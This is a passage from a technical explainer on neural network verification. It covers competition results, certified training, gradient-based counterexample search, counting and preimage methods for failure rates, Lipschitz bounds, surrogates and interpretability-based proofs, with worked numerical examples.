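The comparison slightly exaggerates the value of splitting because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor. The last row shows zero because the designers of that benchmark had removed every image for which plain CROWN could prove robustness. Still, a good relaxation was nearly always enough for the malware networks, while for ACAS Xu it settled well under half of the true properties. α,β-CROWN and two other tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds each, whereas some of the original runs in 2017 took days.

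### Large networks with easy properties

The competition included some large networks, but most of their properties allow very little to vary:

| Network | Parameters | What can vary | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 colour values | 18 of 18 proved |
| Generators of road images | Up to 68 million | Five inputs, each within a small range | 20 of 21 solved |
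| Two-level lattice networks, a special design | Up to 67 million | Two inputs | 32 of 32 solved |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | Up to 37 million | Between 1 and 308 inputs | 194 of 194 proved |

The lattice networks are also simpler than their size suggests, because many of their weights are zero. For VGGNet-16, each of the four tools that proved any of the 18 properties proved at least 15, so most of the properties can't have been very hard to prove. A proof that changing one pixel can't change the answer is a weak guarantee, however large the network is.

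Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. One benchmark contains 60 robustness properties of six image classifiers with seven layers each, and α,β-CROWN solved only 38. Its designer chose the tasks to be difficult, and the same verifier had already failed to solve 18 of them in runs of 1,000 seconds. On another benchmark, for traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, no tool proved any property, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 tasks.

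The difficulty of verifying a ReLU network depends mainly on how many of its neurons can be either on or off within the region. Relusplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more of these neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

The competition's success rates depend heavily on how people choose the tasks. Designers drop tasks that are too easy, and the limit on computing time discourages tasks that would take days. α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of the regular track, but it could settle a different share of the properties that engineers care about.

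### Training a network to be provable

Interval-based certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. It adds the interval bounds to the *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce.

For a classifier with two labels, a common loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is small when the margin m between the two scores is large. Say the margin is 2 for the original image, an attack finds an altered image with a margin of 0.5, and interval arithmetic proves that the margin is never below −1 in the region. These three margins give three losses:

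| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Certified | −1 | 1.31 |

The true worst loss in the region lies between the ordinary loss, 0.47, and the certified loss, 1.31. Ordinary training reduces only the ordinary loss. The original form of interval-based training reduces a weighted average of the two. Because training is unstable if the bounds are very loose from the start, it begins with the ordinary loss alone and a tiny region, then gradually increases both the region and the weight of the certified loss. Once the lower bound on the margin rises above zero, interval arithmetic alone proves that the image is robust.

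Newer methods rely less on the certified loss, because minimizing it constrains the network more than robustness requires. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the certified and adversarial losses. In the example, a weight of 0.1 on the certified loss gives 0.1 × 1.31 + 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.56. SABR computes interval bounds for only a small box inside the region, around an input found by an attack. These bounds prove nothing about the whole region, but that is acceptable during training because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

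The main price is accuracy on ordinary images. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ordinary networks classify about 95 percent of them correctly. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks trained with MTL-IBP:

| Radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
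| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At a radius of 8/255, each colour value may change by up to about 3 percent of its range. A network provably robust to such changes on 35.49 percent of the images misclassifies over 40 percent of the unaltered images.

Certified training doesn't remove the need for computationally intensive verification either. The table's four networks and two others trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, gave 60,000 tasks in total. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds per task and ran out of time on 2,994, so it used about 35 days of computing time on tasks it left undecided.

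Because of these timeouts, either network could be the more robust one. The wide network at 2/255 is provably robust on 60.28 percent of the images, but the true figure is 74.61 percent if it is also robust on every undecided image. For the network of normal width, the range is 66.04 to 72.62 percent, which falls within the wide network's range.

A single pair of accuracies can also mislead people who compare training methods. Changing the weight of the certified loss trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues criticise the usual practice of reporting one setting per method. For each method, they searched for settings where neither accuracy could rise without the other falling. Many published settings were poorly tuned, and recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at large radii. SABR generally did best where standard accuracy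 was high, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Developers should therefore decide how much standard accuracy they can give up before they choose a method.

### When to tighten, shrink the region, retrain or stop

A tighter bound is worth computing only if it could change a decision. For the radio network in the previous section, it could do so only if the permitted error is between 0.082, the largest error seen in tests, and 0.128, the proved bound. The existing proof already shows that the network meets any higher limit, and a test has already exceeded any lower one.

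It makes sense to try optimised slopes first, then a few joint constraints or cutting planes, and then branch and bound. Once splitting has begun, the verifier is unlikely to finish soon if the number of open cases keeps growing while the worst bound among them hardly changes. Splitting every open case once more doubles their number, so doubling the time limit allows only about one more round, and ten more rounds would take about a thousand times as long.

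Shrinking the region is reasonable if it was larger than the system's real use requires, or if something else can protect the part left out. Suppose a verifier proves the boiler property from 92 to 120 °C but can't settle it between 90 and 92. Engineers could add a simple rule that limits the valve to 10 percent open in that range and rely on the proof for the rest. When a verifier splits inputs, even an unfinished run lists the ranges it has proved. But engineers shouldn't shrink a robustness region below the noise that occurs in practice just to obtain a proof.

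Retraining is the right choice if the verifier finds a counterexample that matters, or if so many properties time out that the network is impractical to verify. Whether certified training is worth the lost accuracy depends on the threat. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it loses about 38 correct answers per 100 ordinary images and provides a guarantee for about 35. That may be worthwhile if attackers are likely to alter the images and a wrong answer does serious harm, but not for sorting holiday photographs. Retraining also changes the weights, so the team has to prove again every property it proved for the old network.

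## Finding counterexamples and measuring how much of the input region fails

Relaxation and splitting lower the upper bound on a network's worst output. A search for bad inputs raises the lower bound, because any output the network produces is a lower bound on the worst one. If the search finds a violation, the property is false and there is no need to attempt a proof.

### Searching with gradients

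The usual method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts at a random input and calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each input value would affect the output. It then takes a step that brings the output closer to a violation, moves back to the nearest allowed input if the step left the region, and repeats. For example, the property "y is at most 1.5" is false for the small network from the previous sections, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. At (0.2, 0.1), y is 0.4, and it rises by 2 for each unit of x₁ and doesn't change with x₂. A step of half this gradient leads to (1.2, 0.1), and the nearest allowed input is (1, 0.1), where y is 2, so one step is enough to refute the property. But at (−0.5, 0.2) both neurons are off, so the gradient is zero and the search is stuck. This happens in a quarter of the region, so programs start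 from many points at once. With ten random starts, the chance that all of them get stuck is about one in a million.

Verifiers usually run such a search before attempting a proof. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the typical order, in which the tool first runs PGD from a large batch of starting points, then computes linear bounds once, and uses branch and bound only if both fail. The tool also repeats the search inside the smaller pieces that branch and bound creates, where counterexamples may be easier to find.

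The search for counterexamples comes first because it takes less computation than a proof attempt. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) takes ten PGD steps from one random input. That requires about ten runs of the network and ten gradient calculations, while linear relaxation can take as much computation as thousands of runs. If a search takes 1 percent as long as a proof attempt, it saves time overall as long as it refutes more than one property in a hundred.

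Sometimes the search finds nothing and the proof fails too, as with "y is at most 2.5" before any splitting. We then know only that the worst output lies between the two bounds. A failed search is not a proof, even after many attempts, but the verifier SobolBox comes close to treating it as one. It samples the region, improves the most extreme outputs with an optimiser, and returns "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. Ladner and colleagues report that its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Under the scoring rules of VNN-COMP, guessing raises the expected score only if more than 15 guesses in 16 are right.

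How often a search misses existing counterexamples depends on where they are. SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, includes false properties with planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. A tool that treated failed searches as proofs would wrongly report that these properties hold.

### From "does any input fail?" to "how many do?"

A counterexample shows that a network fails on at least one input, but the network could fail on one input in a billion or on half of them. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the *violation rate*, the number of failing inputs divided by the number of inputs in the region. The paper treats the inputs as a fine grid because computers store numbers with limited precision. For continuous inputs, the rate is a ratio of areas or volumes instead.

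A verifier can bound this fraction by cutting the region into pieces. Suppose the small network fails whenever y is at least 1. For each piece, the linear bounds may show that every input fails, that none does, or neither:

| Pieces | Share proved to fail | Share proved safe | Undecided | Bounds on the failing fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Four quadrants | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
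| Right-hand quadrants cut into four each | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |

In the two left-hand quadrants, the upper bound on y is 1. y reaches it only at the corners (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have no area, so these quadrants add nothing to the failing fraction. The last row has eight squares on the right, each a sixteenth of the region. In the four where x₁ is at least 0.5, y is at least 1, so every input fails. The other four remain undecided.

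The true fraction is 0.3125. The strip where x₁ ≥ 0.5 contributes a quarter, and the two triangles next to it, where x₁ < 0.5 and x₁ + |x₂| ≥ 1, contribute another sixteenth.

The lower bound on the failing fraction is the share of the input region proved to fail, the upper bound is 1 minus the share proved safe, and the gap between them is the share still undecided. To narrow that gap, a verifier should first split large undecided pieces, whereas to find the worst output it first splits pieces with bad bounds, however small they are.

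Adding up shares is valid only if the pieces don't overlap and leave no gaps, so a programming mistake in the partitioning would make every result wrong. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) proves for one verifier, VeRAPAk, that the pieces share no volume and that their volumes add up to that of the original region.

The same calculation works with probabilities instead of areas. The algorithm in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) keeps splitting the input region until the probability of the undecided pieces falls below a chosen limit. *BaB-prob* (2025) computes similar bounds but splits according to whether neurons are on or off.

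### Why counting is harder than deciding

A verifier that only has to decide whether a property holds can stop at the first counterexample. To compute the exact fraction of the input region that violates the property, it has to account for the whole region, however many counterexamples it has already found.

Such problems belong to a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which contains the counting versions of problems in NP. Counting the failing inputs also tells you whether there are any, but nobody knows an efficient way to get the count from a method that only decides whether failures exist. Counting can be hard even when deciding is easy. For example, a computer can quickly decide whether everyone in a group can be paired with someone they know, but counting the ways to pair them is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P.

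Marzari and colleagues prove that counting a network's failing inputs is #P-complete. They build on the original hardness proof for verification, which turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. They show that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one failing input, so counting the failing inputs also counts the solutions.

Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in each piece fails and whether any passes. If a piece contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took between three and four hours. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

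A faster method, CountingProVe, gives bounds with a known probability of error. It samples failing inputs, cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, it counts the failures in what remains and multiplies by 2^s. Each failing input had a 1 in 2^s chance of remaining after the cuts, so the result is right on average.

A single result can still be much too high. Markov's inequality implies that a result exceeds the true number by a factor of more than 2^β with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe therefore divides each result by 2^β and keeps the smallest from t runs, which is too high only if all t divided results are too high. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this happens with probability at most 2^(−7), or 0.8 percent. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the number of failures.

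Marzari and colleagues tried this on property 2 of ACAS Xu, which most of the networks violate. They list five networks, each of which took about four hours:

| Network | Lower bound on failures | Upper bound on failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% | 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.23% | 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 0.74% | 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.67% | 4.10% |
| 2.7 | 2.35% | 5.22% |

These bounds can't identify the safest of several networks, which is one proposed use of such counts, because all five failure rates could be 3 percent. Random sampling would do better. If 3 percent of inputs fail, testing 10,000 random inputs gives a 99 percent confidence interval less than one percentage point wide, and running networks this small 10,000 times takes very little time.

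Sampling becomes impractical when failures are rare. To show with 99 percent confidence that fewer than one input in a billion fails, a tester would need about 4.6 billion random inputs with no failures. Proving the property on pieces of the input region avoids this problem and also shows where the failures can be, which a percentage doesn't.

### Approximating the set of inputs that satisfy a property

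Linear bounds vary from point to point within a box, and labelling the whole box as safe or failing discards that information. Preimage methods use it. The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into that set. For the small network, the preimage of "y is at least 1" is the failing region.

One of the small network's linear lower bounds is y ≥ 2x₁, which holds over the whole square, so y is at least 1 wherever x₁ ≥ 0.5. This proves that the strip with x₁ ≥ 0.5, a quarter of the region, fails before we have split anything. The strip is an under-approximation of the preimage. An upper bound on y gives an over-approximation, because any input where the upper bound is below 1 is safe.

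The best slopes for this purpose can differ from the best slopes for finding the smallest output. The bound y ≥ 2x₁ comes from setting both lower slopes to 1. Setting them to 0 gives the bound y ≥ 0, which matches the exact minimum but doesn't prove that any input fails.

Cutting the four undecided squares along these lines tightens the bounds on the failing fraction from between 0.25 and 0.5 to between 0.3125 and 0.3334, and the lower bound is the true fraction. In two of the squares, one neuron is always on and the other always off, so the bounds on y are exact and separate the failing triangle from the rest. In the other two, the upper bound on y is 1.5x₁ + 0.5|x₂| + 0.25, which leaves only a thin sliver where y might reach 1.

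Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general tool, *PREMAP*. It approximates the preimage from inside and outside with *polytopes*, shapes with flat sides. It adjusts the slopes to make the inner polytopes as large as possible or the outer ones as small as possible. Then it picks the piece where the approximation and the true preimage seem to differ most in volume, splits it on an input or a neuron, and repeats. It can stop at any time with a valid approximation.

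The team measured *coverage*, the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. An under-approximation with a coverage of 0.75 contains three quarters of the inputs that satisfy the property. PREMAP stops once it reaches a target, which was 0.9 for the first two tasks below and 0.75 for the others:

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Coverage | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
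| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 0.95 | 4 | 1.1 s |
| Avoiding aircraft by climbing or descending | 4 | 21 | 0.91 | 15 | 11 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 0.76 | 66 | 31 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 2 layers of 64 | 0.75 | 97 | 76 s |
| Flying in formation | 8 | 2 layers of 256 | 0.75 | 677 | 590 s |
| Reading a digit, each pixel changed by up to 0.08 | 784 | 6 layers of 100 | 0.75 | 290 | 218 s |
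| Reading a digit, each pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 784 | 6 layers of 100 | 0.75 | 563 | 366 s |

Computing the exact preimage took an average of 53 minutes for the parking network and 106 minutes for the aircraft networks, although each has only about 20 hidden neurons. The exact method was unusable for the larger controllers.

PREMAP can also prove that a property holds for at least a given share of the region. In one scenario, a spacecraft is descending fast and should fire its main engine. PREMAP took about seven minutes to show that the controller does so for 90 percent of the inputs. The controller may also fire the engine on some or all of the other 10 percent, because PREMAP's under-approximation can leave out inputs that satisfy the property.

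These percentages are estimates because PREMAP calculates volumes from random points, although every input in an inner polytope provably satisfies the property. For one image of a digit, α,β-CROWN couldn't determine within 300 seconds whether the network was robust to changes of up to 0.04 per pixel. Zhang and colleagues report that PREMAP covered 100 percent of the region, "up to sampling error", with two polytopes in three seconds. This doesn't prove robustness, because a small failing area could lie between the sampled points.

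### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, improved the tool in several ways, including a better choice of which neuron to split. They tested the new version, PREMAP2, on traffic signs with a small rectangular patch in which every pixel could take any colour, as if somebody had put a sticker on the sign. Each run had ten minutes to reach a coverage of 0.9:

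| Network | Runs completed by PREMAP | Runs completed by PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers of 300 neurons | 50% | 85% |
| Three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | 36% | 70% |

The first layer of the convolutional network alone has 28,800 neurons, far more than any network in the earlier experiments had. But the patches were only three to six pixels on a side, so most of each image stayed fixed.

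PREMAP2 also reports confidence intervals for its volumes. With 2,000 samples at each step, the 90 percent intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

Other researchers accept statistical guarantees for the regions themselves. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) returns boxes in which, with a chosen confidence, at most a small share of the inputs is unsafe. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised decision trees to propose regions, then refines them by further sampling. Such methods can handle problems that are too large for exact methods, but a region may still contain a counterexample, so they are acceptable for estimating a failure rate but not for ruling out every attack.

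Approximate preimages are also useful during training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) adds an approximate search for violating regions to the training of networks that certify a controller's safety. Finding whole regions of violations instead of single counterexamples reduces the number of rounds of training and verification.

### When a fraction is useful

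Knowing the fraction of inputs that fail is most useful when some failures are inevitable and a team has to decide what to do about them. If two networks both violate a property, tight bounds on their violation rates can show which one violates it less often. A map of the failing region is even more useful, because engineers can send those inputs to a simpler backup system and use the network for the rest.

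A small failing fraction offers little protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. PGD can find a failing region that random sampling would almost never hit. Volume is especially misleading when the input has many dimensions. For example, suppose the input region contains all images in which each of 784 pixels differs from an original by at most 0.08. Images that differ by at most 0.04 per pixel make up about 1 part in 2^784 of the volume, or 1 in 10^236, so a network could misclassify all of them and still have a failing fraction of practically zero.

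Even without an attacker, the share of the volume that fails equals the probability of failure only if all inputs are equally likely. The small network fails on 31 percent of its input region, but in real use it would fail at least 90 percent of the time if x₁ were above 0.5 for 90 percent of inputs, and at most 1 percent of the time if x₁ were negative for 99 percent of them. Marzari and colleagues interpret the violation rate as the probability of violating the property, but for ACAS Xu that would require every combination of distance, angle, heading and speed in the region to be equally common.

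The remedy is to weight inputs by how often they occur, or by how much harm a failure would do. Björklund and colleagues used a statistical model of the population to weight the inputs of a small network that predicts whether a person has a high income. The network had five inputs, and its training data left out the person's sex. In about 35 seconds, PREMAP2 estimated that the network predicts a high income for 51.1 to 53.2 percent of women and 66.9 to 68.5 percent of men. The difference is therefore between 13.7 and 17.4 percentage points. These bounds are tight enough to show that the network exceeds a limit of 10 points, but not to determine whether it exceeds a limit of 15.

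Weighting makes the estimates less precise when real inputs cluster in a small part of the region, because most of the random points then get almost no weight. In the income experiment, the weighted samples gave only as much precision as about 4 to 7 percent as many unweighted samples. The bounds also describe only the population in the model. If the people who use the system differ from that population, a longer run won't correct the mismatch.

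## Approximating behaviour over the whole input space

We can picture the output of a network with two inputs as a surface whose height at each point of the input plane is the output for that input. If a simpler surface stays within a known distance of the real one, bounds on the simpler surface give bounds on the network everywhere. Linear relaxation builds such surfaces from the network's weights, neuron by neuron. Other methods start from a limit on how steep the surface can be, a simpler model with a proven error bound, or an explanation of how the network works.

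### Cones from a limit on slope

A *Lipschitz constant* L is a cap on how fast a function can change. For every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|.

Suppose f has one input between 0 and 1, its Lipschitz constant L is 2, and we know three values: f(0) = 0.2, f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(1) = 0.3. The first value implies that f(x) is between 0.2 − 2x and 0.2 + 2x. Each known value gives a cone-shaped lower bound and a cone-shaped upper bound on f.

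Between two neighbouring points a and b, the upper cones meet at height (f(a) + f(b))/2 + L(b − a)/2. This gives peaks of 0.85 at x = 0.325 and 0.9 at x = 0.7. The maximum of f therefore lies between 0.5, the largest known value, and 0.9. The upper bound proves "f is at most 1" but leaves "f is at most 0.7" undecided.

If the limit is T, evaluating f at x rules out violations within a distance (T − f(x))/L of x. With a limit of 1, the three evaluations cover the ranges from 0 to 0.4, from 0.25 to 0.75 and from 0.65 to 1, which together include every input. With a limit of 0.7, they leave gaps between 0.25 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8. A higher limit needs fewer evaluations because each one covers a wider range.

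To close the gaps, we can evaluate f where the upper bound is highest, at x = 0.7. Suppose the value there is 0.6. The old peak of 0.9 then splits into two peaks of 0.75, halfway between the old peak and the new value. If f(0.325) is 0.4, the peak of 0.85 likewise splits into two peaks of 0.625. The maximum now lies between 0.6 and 0.75, and evaluating f at the two peaks of 0.75 will prove that it stays below the limit of 0.7 if both values are below 0.65. Piyavskii and Shubert published this search method in 1972.

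### The cost of more inputs

The method works well for one input, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose L is 2, every input lies between 0 and 1, and we measure the distance between two points by the largest difference in any single input. To bound the maximum of f to within 0.01, we can divide the input space into cubes with sides of 0.01 and evaluate f at the centre of each. No point is more than 0.005 from a centre, so f can be at most 0.01 higher than its value at the nearest centre. One input requires 100 evaluations. Five inputs require 100^5, or 10^10, which would take almost three hours at a million evaluations per second. An image with 784 pixels would require 10^1568 evaluations.

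Adaptive search can avoid most of these evaluations if the function is far below its maximum in most places. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, proved that the number needed to find the maximum and certify it to within ε is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d,

where d is the number of inputs. With five inputs and ε = 0.01, the integral is 10^10 for a constant function. For a function that falls steadily from a peak in one corner, f(x) = −max(x₁, …, x₅), it is about 13. The actual number of evaluations is the integral times a constant that can be large, but the contrast is still enormous.

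A constant function is the hardest case. Any single evaluation finds its maximum, but to certify that maximum, the search has to rule out a small hidden bump everywhere. A network whose output is nearly constant across its input region can therefore be harder to certify this way than one with a single clear peak, unless the limit is well above its usual output.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, applied the search to neural networks. In their tool, DeepGO, an outer search varies the first input, and each of its evaluations requires an inner search over the second input, which may require a search over the third, and so on. To save work, the adaptive version compares all unfinished searches and continues the one whose bounds leave the most room for improvement.

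DeepGO only has to run the network, so its running time depends mainly on the number of inputs that can vary. It also works with layers that Reluplex can't handle, such as sigmoid and softmax. On six networks with two inputs each, it took about 5 seconds on average on a notebook computer. For a network with 1,000 neurons, it took 1.8 seconds. On the same network, SHERLOCK, a tool based on integer programming, took almost 8 minutes on a more powerful machine, and Reluplex timed out.

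In another test, eight pixels of a small image of a handwritten 0 could take any value. DeepGO found that the network's confidence in "0" stayed between 74.36 and 99.98 percent, so the network always classified the image as 0. For an image of a 9, another network's confidence in the right label could fall to 1.8 percent. Eight pixels are very few compared with the 784 that vary in many robustness properties.

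### Where the slope limit comes from

All of these bounds depend on L. If the value is too high, the bounds are loose, and if it is too low, they may be false.

The quickest sound method is to work out how much each layer can magnify a change in its input and multiply the results. In the small network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), each layer can double a change, which gives L = 4. But the layers never both double the same change, and the true constant is 2. A single evaluation at the centre of the region, (0, 0), gives y = 0, and no input is further than 1 from the centre. So L = 4 gives y ≤ 4, the same bound as interval arithmetic, while L = 2 gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum.

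In deep networks, the product can be far too high, for the same reason that interval bounds are. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so finding L exactly may take as much work as the original verification problem. Methods based on semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, fall between these extremes. Newer versions split the calculation into a series of smaller ones, roughly layer by layer, so they work for larger networks. A verifier can also compute a constant for only the region it is checking, which is often much lower than the constant for all inputs.

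Two reviews, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), describe the same trade-off in computing the Lipschitz constant L. Exact methods are limited to small networks, while methods that estimate L from sampled slopes are fast and often close to the true value but give no guarantee.

DeepGO's practical version estimates L by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring points it has evaluated and multiplying it by a factor greater than 1. For the three points above, the steepest slope is 0.6, so a factor of 1.5 gives an estimate of 0.9 for L. This lowers the upper bound on f from 0.9 to 0.625. We would then accept the limit of 0.7, although a function with a true constant of 2 can exceed it between the points. Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate becomes high enough as the points fill the region, but a real run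 stops after finitely many points. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same rule, and *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) extends the search to networks that control physical systems. A real proof requires a proved value of L, even if it makes the search slower.

### Simpler models with a proved error

A *surrogate* is a simpler function g used in place of f. If |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e for every x in the region, the maximum of f is within e of the maximum of g. When g is linear on a box, its maximum is at a corner and takes almost no time to compute.

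A surrogate proves nothing about the original without a proved bound on its error. Drawing straight lines through the three known points, (0, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.3), gives a surrogate that matches f at every point we tested. Its maximum is 0.5, but f itself may reach 0.9. More test points would make this less likely, but without the limit on slope, f could still take any value at the inputs between them. With L = 2, f is never more than 0.48 from the lines, so f is at most 0.98.

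A good surrogate can need far fewer pieces than the cones. Take f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. If we divide this interval into equal parts and bound f using its value at each centre, we need 100 evaluations to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. Four straight pieces, each placed to balance the error above and below the curve, reduce the error to 0.008. Halving the width of the pieces halves the error of the cones but divides the error of the lines by four. Higher-degree polynomial pieces can follow a curve even more closely, but finding their maximum takes more work.

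For a neural network, a verifier can prove a bound on the approximation error. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark called LinearizeNN, in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers put an image generator in front of this network, so the combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings.

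The surrogate is a set of linear models, each for one region of these inputs. The verifier has to prove that

Ax + b + u_low ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u_high

for every x in the region, where Ax + b is the linear model and the two u terms set the width of the error band. VNN-LIB could not yet compare outputs with inputs, so the designers changed the network to pass its inputs through to the output layer and subtract the linear model there. Engineers can then use the linear models in place of the network when they analyse how the aircraft moves over time. As in the slanted-handwriting benchmark, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

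### Smaller networks as surrogates

A surrogate can also be a smaller neural network, which does not have to match the original closely if its error is always in a known direction. For example, if the small network's output is never lower than the original's, proving that the small network never exceeds a maximum proves the same for the original.

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher et al., 2022) illustrates this with a network that has one input x, between 20 and 21, and two hidden neurons with values 10x and x. The output is 3 × 10x + 4 × x = 34x, which is at most 714. To merge the two neurons, we keep the larger incoming weight, 10, and add the outgoing weights, 3 and 4. The merged network outputs 70x, which is always higher than the original output.

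Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 800. The merged network violates it at x = 20, where it outputs 1,400, but the original network outputs only 680 there. The counterexample is false, so the verifier splits the merged neuron and tries again. SLAM uses the same loop of abstraction and refinement for device drivers.

Cohen and colleagues try to avoid such false counterexamples by raising the limit. The merged network's output is at least 1,400 and the original's is at most 714, so they differ by at least 686. It is therefore enough to prove that the merged network never exceeds 800 + 686 = 1,486, and its maximum is 1,470. However, this calculation uses the bound of 714 on the original network, which already proves the property. In general, the merged network can stay below the raised limit only if the bound on the original network is already below the original limit.

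Their tool finished 2,674 problems, compared with 1,618 for the older method, but most of the improvement probably comes from its tighter bounds. On the ACAS Xu problems, it finished 851 with the tighter bounds and 397 with plain interval bounds, the same number as the older method.

### Compact proofs from an understanding of the weights

Cones and error bands treat a network mostly as an unknown function. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* instead study a network's weights to work out what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether that understanding can shorten a proof that covers every possible input.

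The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head, which lets the network combine information from different positions. There are 64^4 possible sequences, about 16.8 million, few enough for the researchers to test the models on all of them. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent.

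The weights implement a simple method in which the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4, so in the sequence 5, 20, 7, 19, about 77 percent of the attention goes to 20 and nearly all the rest to 19. The order of the numbers has little effect.

Each proof has two parts. One is a theorem, written by people, that a certain calculation on the weights of any model never returns more than that model's true accuracy. The other is the calculation, run on one model. The length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation.

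| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47, about 141 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Check simple sequences only | 2^25, about 34 million | 0.9531 |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2^21, about 2 million | 0.702 |

The proof with 2^25 operations relies on attention computing a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. A simple sequence contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last one, and one other. To cover 9, 30, 12, 5, for instance, the proof checks sequences such as 9, 30, 9, 5 and 12, 30, 12, 5. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64^4 to 64^3. It also lowers the bound, because if one of the simple sequences fails, the proof counts the mixture as a failure even if the network gets it right.

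A proof that takes only 2^21 operations can't check every combination of three numbers. Attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence, so the proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst member of the group each time. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately and adds the results.

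Adding separate worst cases can give a bound far below the true minimum. Suppose two parts share a variable y. When y is 0, the first part contributes 0 and the second between 9 and 11. When y is 1, the first contributes 10 and the second between −1 and 1. The sum is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives a bound of −1. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the second part's average for each y, 10 or 0, into the first part. The first part is then always 10, the remainder is at least −1, and the bound is 9, which is exact. They can do this because they know which parts vary with which variables. Without this step, the proof takes about as many operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 0.349 instead of 0.702.

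A short proof is unnecessary for a model this small, because every sequence can be run. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, four positions allow 6 × 10^18 sequences, so a proof that avoids checking them all would be valuable. The short proofs also test the explanation. Among models that Gross and colleagues analysed with the same type of proof, those whose attention matched the simple description more closely tended to get better bounds. For measuring average accuracy, though, the method is much less precise than testing random sequences, as CountingProVe was compared with random testing on ACAS Xu.

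### Why unexplained noise ruins the bounds

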